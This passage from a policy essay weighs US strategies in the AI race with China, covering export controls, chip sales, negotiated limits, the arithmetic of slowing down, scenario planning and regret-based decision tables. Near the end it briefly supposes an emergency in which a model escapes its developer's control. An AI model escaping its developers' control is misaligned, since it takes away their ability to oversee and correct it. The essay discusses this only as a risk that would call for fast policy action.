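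McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations in July that Washington probably can't stop distillation completely. But distillation replaces only part of a model's training, and Chinese developers need American chips for the rest and for serving customers abroad, so McGuire would deny them those chips.

This policy depends on forecasts that compute will decide who leads and that China can't soon replace American chips. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months also requires that being ahead helps America get further ahead. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter rules would give America about 11 times China's compute. In the simple model of the lag, an 11-fold gap produces a lag of ten and a half months. A 24-month lag would require a 225-fold gap (15²), so the upper end of Anthropic's range depends on America using its compute to develop better methods that China can't copy. ChinAI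 objects to the assumption that AI able to transform the world will arrive within two years. If it takes ten, China has much longer to build its own chips.

Others want to spread American technology by selling it. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in Foreign Affairs that the Trump administration approved H200 sales to China because it believed "good enough" chips would earn American companies money and strengthen American technical standards without endangering the US lead. Ryan Hass argues in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that Washington can threaten to stop selling chips only while China is buying them. He thinks the export controls used up a threat that might have helped deter aggression against Taiwan.

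The case for selling to China depends on Chinese companies staying dependent on American chips without using them to catch up. Beijing discouraged H20 purchases in 2025, which is evidence against continued dependence. Selling to other countries is much less controversial. Anthropic supports it too, because countries that build on American systems are less likely to adopt Chinese ones.

Kahl expects neither country to win outright. He predicts an "asymmetric" division in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker, cheaper models and put AI into machines and factories. He thinks Washington should prepare for a long competition and work with Beijing on shared dangers. Hass likewise expects the two countries to develop AI side by side, with no decisive edge for either. Both assume that a lead in models doesn't automatically bring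 a lead in everything else. That assumption could fail quickly if AI research began to accelerate itself and the leader kept the results secret.

The fourth policy is to negotiate limits with China. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) called on the two governments to define urgent safety concerns, share research and explore slowing down together. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) favored more limited cooperation, which he argued is possible without trust. He thought a full treaty was too ambitious because the two countries can't yet agree on which AI risks are most serious. He also warned that a deal covering only what they can agree on today could become obsolete as the technology changes.

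The model for a smaller deal is the November 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the Brookings collection, David Edelman writes that experts outside government first discussed what the technology could really do, officials from both countries then held quiet talks, and the leaders finally made a short public promise. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes extending the same principle to biological threats that AI makes worse.

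Negotiators have to predict either that Beijing will keep a promise or that Washington will notice if it doesn't. Breaches of any limit on training are hard to detect, because satellites can show how much cooling a data centre has but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. A promise about nuclear weapons is also hard to verify, but each country gives up little by keeping it. Each would give up more by training weaker models, so it would be more tempted to cheat.

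### Can the lead pay for safety?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Soon afterwards, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei went further in September, arguing that developers must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

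Scott Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In October, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months and cautioned against protecting it at the expense of safety (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026).

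How much time a lead buys depends on how far each country slows down. Suppose American developers work at a fraction f of their old pace and Chinese developers at a fraction g. A lead of L months then lasts

L / (g − f) months

| American pace | Chinese pace | A six-month lead lasts | A nine-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Unchanged | 6 months | 9 months |
| 50% | Unchanged | 12 months | 18 months |
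| 80% | Unchanged | 30 months | 45 months |
| 50% | 75% | 24 months | 36 months |

In the last row, Chinese progress also slows because there are fewer new American models and ideas to copy. Nobody knows how large that effect would be. If China didn't slow, a government that wanted to keep three months in reserve could go at half pace for only six to 12 months.

Most proposed safety rules would shorten the American lead far less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the main proposals at perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that means losing 2 percent of effective compute, the lead shrinks by about three days under the simple model. So someone can reasonably oppose a pause because of China and still support safety testing.

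Even a real slowdown might not make the United States fall behind China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor and could do research 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. On those figures, the American laboratory could cut its research compute by about 70 percent and still keep up with the Chinese one.

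The chips America saved could run AI systems that defend networks or do other useful work. If China has one unit of compute and uses half for research, it has half a unit left. America, with nine units, could match that research and have 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might lose little time, because accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

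Most estimates of the lag stayed between four and eight months during 2026, which weakens this argument. If American research had been nearly twice as fast and Chinese developers hadn't copied any of it, the lag should have kept growing. Parrack accepts that a lead means little if rivals can distil models or steal their weights, and wants to use the extra time to improve security. Whether America can slow down without losing its lead therefore depends partly on how well its laboratories keep secrets, which outsiders can't easily check.

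Parrack considers other ways the plan could fail, including China pooling its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies split nine units of compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project with one unit. Weak export controls would reduce the advantage further.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, reported that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate over an AI slowdown as trying to contain China. If Chinese officials agree, an American slowdown is unlikely to persuade them to slow down as well. It would help if Washington first said what it would do in return for Chinese restraint.

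### Eight possible worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, offers a way to plan without settling these disagreements. It sorts possible futures by three questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a while, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is trying to reach the frontier first or mainly to use and imitate what others invent. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

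| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China races | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Get there first and guard the result |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Use a lone lead responsibly, slowing down if needed |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Build defences against AI that spreads everywhere |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep up in a long contest of research and adoption |
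| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and shared benefits |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad before China spreads its own |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the usual choice |

Anthropic's May paper is mostly a plan for World 1. Someone who puts exports first is probably assuming World 7, where secrecy achieves little. The case for export controls depends heavily on which world is assumed. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them as far as possible in World 1, keep them in World 5 and expect the least from them in World 7. In World 3, the controls might only gain time.

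The paper advises officials to start with the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. They should then ask what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and whether they could reverse the policy. The government would keep a plan ready for every world, and intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds were changing. Some investments, such as those in energy supply, basic research, skilled workers and alliances, are useful in most worlds, so officials can make them without knowing which world they are in.

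Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that reality will often fall between the possible answers to the table's three questions, and that the answers can affect each other. For example, if AI improves slowly, China's usual delay of about seven months hardly matters and copying is effectively easy. If AI research accelerates sharply, the same delay could leave China several generations of models behind.

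Calling a policy safe in every world can also hide a disagreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead, both to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. Hass would dispute that this is low-regret, because he thinks the export controls sped up China's drive for self-reliance. The list also recommends diplomacy that keeps later cooperation possible. This is easier to defend in all eight worlds because talking commits neither government to much.

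### Choosing a plan without trusting one forecast

Sullivan and Feldman explain how to list futures but not how to weigh a good result in one against a bad result in another. The RAND think tank developed a method for that, called robust decision making. It is for what RAND calls deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to consequences or how likely those consequences are. Planners have used it for water supplies, energy and coastal protection.

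*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that begins with possible plans, whereas an ordinary analysis predicts the future and then looks for the best plan. A computer tests each plan against a very large number of plausible futures. Analysts look for what the failures have in common, such as a water shortage combined with fast population growth, and change the plan to cope with those conditions. They then test it again and show decision-makers what the added protection would cost. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to choosing a mix of munitions when planners can't know which enemy or war they will face.

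A small example illustrates the reasoning by comparing three plans across three possible futures. The gap between the US and China may stay stable, China may catch up, or the American lead may compound. Plan 1 sets fixed long-term rules suited to today's gap. Plan 2 puts everything into lengthening the lead. Plan 3 uses measures that officials can adjust. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

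| Plan | Stable gap | China level | Compounding lead | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed rules | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2. Everything on the lead | 4 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 3. Adjustable | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future. If the lead compounds, Plan 2 scores 9 and Plan 1 scores 3, so choosing Plan 1 means a regret of 6. A plan's maximum regret can be calculated without knowing how likely each future is. Plan 3 has the smallest maximum regret because it is never more than 3 points below the best choice.

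Officials who trust their probabilities can calculate average payoffs instead. If the stable gap has a 90 percent chance and the other futures have 5 percent each, Plan 1 averages

0.9 × 9 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 8.35

and Plan 3 averages 6.9, so hedging would be a mistake. If the chances are 50, 25 and 25 percent, Plan 3 averages 6.5, Plan 1 averages 5.75 and Plan 2 averages 5.

The best plan often doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. Plan 1 has the highest average only if the chance of a stable gap is at least 60 to 67 percent, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between the other outcomes. Plan 2 is best only if the chance of a compounding lead is more than 50 percent. Plan 3 is best in all other cases, which make up about 62 percent of the possible combinations of probabilities. Two advisers who put the chance of a stable gap at 35 and 55 percent would therefore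 both choose Plan 3, provided that neither gave a compounding lead more than a 50 percent chance.

However, adding a plan that the largest-regret rule would reject can change which of the other plans it recommends. For example, a fourth plan might earn nothing in the first two futures and 13 if the lead compounds. Its largest regret would be 9, so the rule would reject it. But it would raise the best possible payoff in the third future, increasing Plan 3's largest regret to 7 while Plan 2's stayed at 5. The rule would then recommend Plan 2, although the payoffs of Plans 2 and 3 had not changed. Officials should therefore be suspicious if an unrealistic option changes the recommendation.

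Choosing which futures to plan for also requires implicit judgments about probability. An analyst who leaves out a Chinese lead has treated it as too unlikely to matter, and including it might favour a plan with stronger defences. Robust planning still depends on such judgments, but it makes them easier to see and argue about.

### Making a plan adjustable

An adjustable plan needs signals that officials have agreed to act on. The lag alone is a poor signal because it rises and falls with release dates. If a Chinese model came out every six months, each four months behind on release, a rule that tightened controls whenever the lag fell below five months would apply for one month in every six. Officials could avoid these false alarms by comparing lags on release days and waiting for more than one release before acting.

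They would also need to follow the gap in ability, because a lead can compound while the lag in months stays the same. The thresholds below are only illustrations:

| What officials want to detect | Observable sign | Response to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| China drawing level | Two Chinese developers match the American frontier within two months, on tests with private questions | More money for cyber defence and adoption; talks that don't assume an American lead |
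| A compounding lead | The ECI gap stays above 16 points for six months | Stronger security at laboratories; a decision on whether to slow down |
| Controls that don't work | Chinese models trained entirely under the new rules are no further behind on release | Better enforcement, or an end to rules that only cost sales |

The six-month wait in the second row is important because one day's gap can be a weak reason to change policy. In November, Fable 5.2 scored more than 18 points above Kimi K3, but Moonshot had already released K3.1 Pro and other Chinese flagship models were still to come.

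Review dates should depend on when evidence will be available. Three months after a new rule takes effect, officials can check whether companies are obeying it but not whether it is affecting the race, because of the delay between chip sales and finished models. Washington could review enforcement every quarter and wait until at least two affected Chinese models have been released before judging the rule's effect on the race.

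How easily officials can reverse a measure also matters. Washington can't take back a chip once a Chinese company has it, but it can order a data centre abroad to stop serving that company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that selling chips gains 3 points if the gap stays stable and loses 5 if China uses them to draw level. Renting out the same chips gains 2 points if the gap stays stable and loses only 1 if China draws level, because Washington can end the lease. If China has a 30 percent chance of drawing level, selling averages 0.6 points and renting averages 1.1. Selling is better only if the chance is below 20 percent. Renting loses its advantage if officials can't tell who is using the chips.

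Officials can use the same arithmetic to judge when better measurement is worth paying for. With chances of 50, 25 and 25 percent, an official who knew the outcome before choosing could average 8.25 points, compared with 6.5 for Plan 3, so perfect information would be worth 1.75 points. With chances of 90, 5 and 5 percent, it would be worth only half a point. Real tests are never perfect, but they are most useful when officials are unsure and the result would change their choice.

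CAISI could give every major Chinese and American model the same set of private tests, including American models that developers haven't released. When it replaced a test, it could run the old and new versions together for a few months. The government would then know whether a wider gap came from better American models or from harder questions. The government could also publish its thresholds for action before seeing the scores, which would make it harder to choose a favourable measure later.

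### Objections to keeping options open

Waiting for evidence before writing strict rules can take too long. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei's preference for starting with transparency laws and writing stricter rules once those laws have produced evidence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until almost three years later, in September 2025. Amodei thought very powerful AI might be only one or two years away. Legislators could save time by writing the stricter rules now and having them take effect once a specified test result is reached. They would still have to agree on the test, and a badly chosen one could trigger the wrong response.

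Flexibility also has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. If changing course lowers Plan 3's score by one point in every future, its average at probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent falls from 6.5 to 5.5, below Plan 1's 5.75. Its largest regret rises to 4 but is still lower than the other plans'. An official who cares about the average should now choose the fixed rules, while one who mainly wants to avoid a bad mistake should still choose the adjustable plan.

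Companies bear much of that cost. In June 2026, Dean Ball pointed out that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts six months, each week of delay uses up about 4 percent of it. Ball added that companies building data centres worth $100 billion expect to sell to the whole world, so their investment is riskier if a government might restrict their customers at any time. Ball was working for OpenAI by July, so he has an interest in the matter, but any developer would face the same problem.

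A published procedure for changing the rules would help, because companies can plan around a rule that changes only after a stated test result and 90 days' notice, even if they can't predict the result. But companies could also manipulate the procedure. A Chinese developer close to a threshold could delay a release, and American companies would lobby over which tests counted. Using several measures, some of them private, would make manipulation harder but also make the rules less predictable. An emergency, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would still require faster action.

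Some decisions cannot be reversed. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, anyone could keep a copy, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing could withdraw them. McGuire warns that users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so releasing one that could hack companies by itself would be a permanent change. Officials should demand more evidence before allowing such a release than before trying a licence they can cancel. But waiting can also be irreversible. If AI research accelerates and the leader's advantage compounds, a government that spends a year collecting evidence may not be able to regain the options it had at the start, even through tighter controls or an agreement with its rival.
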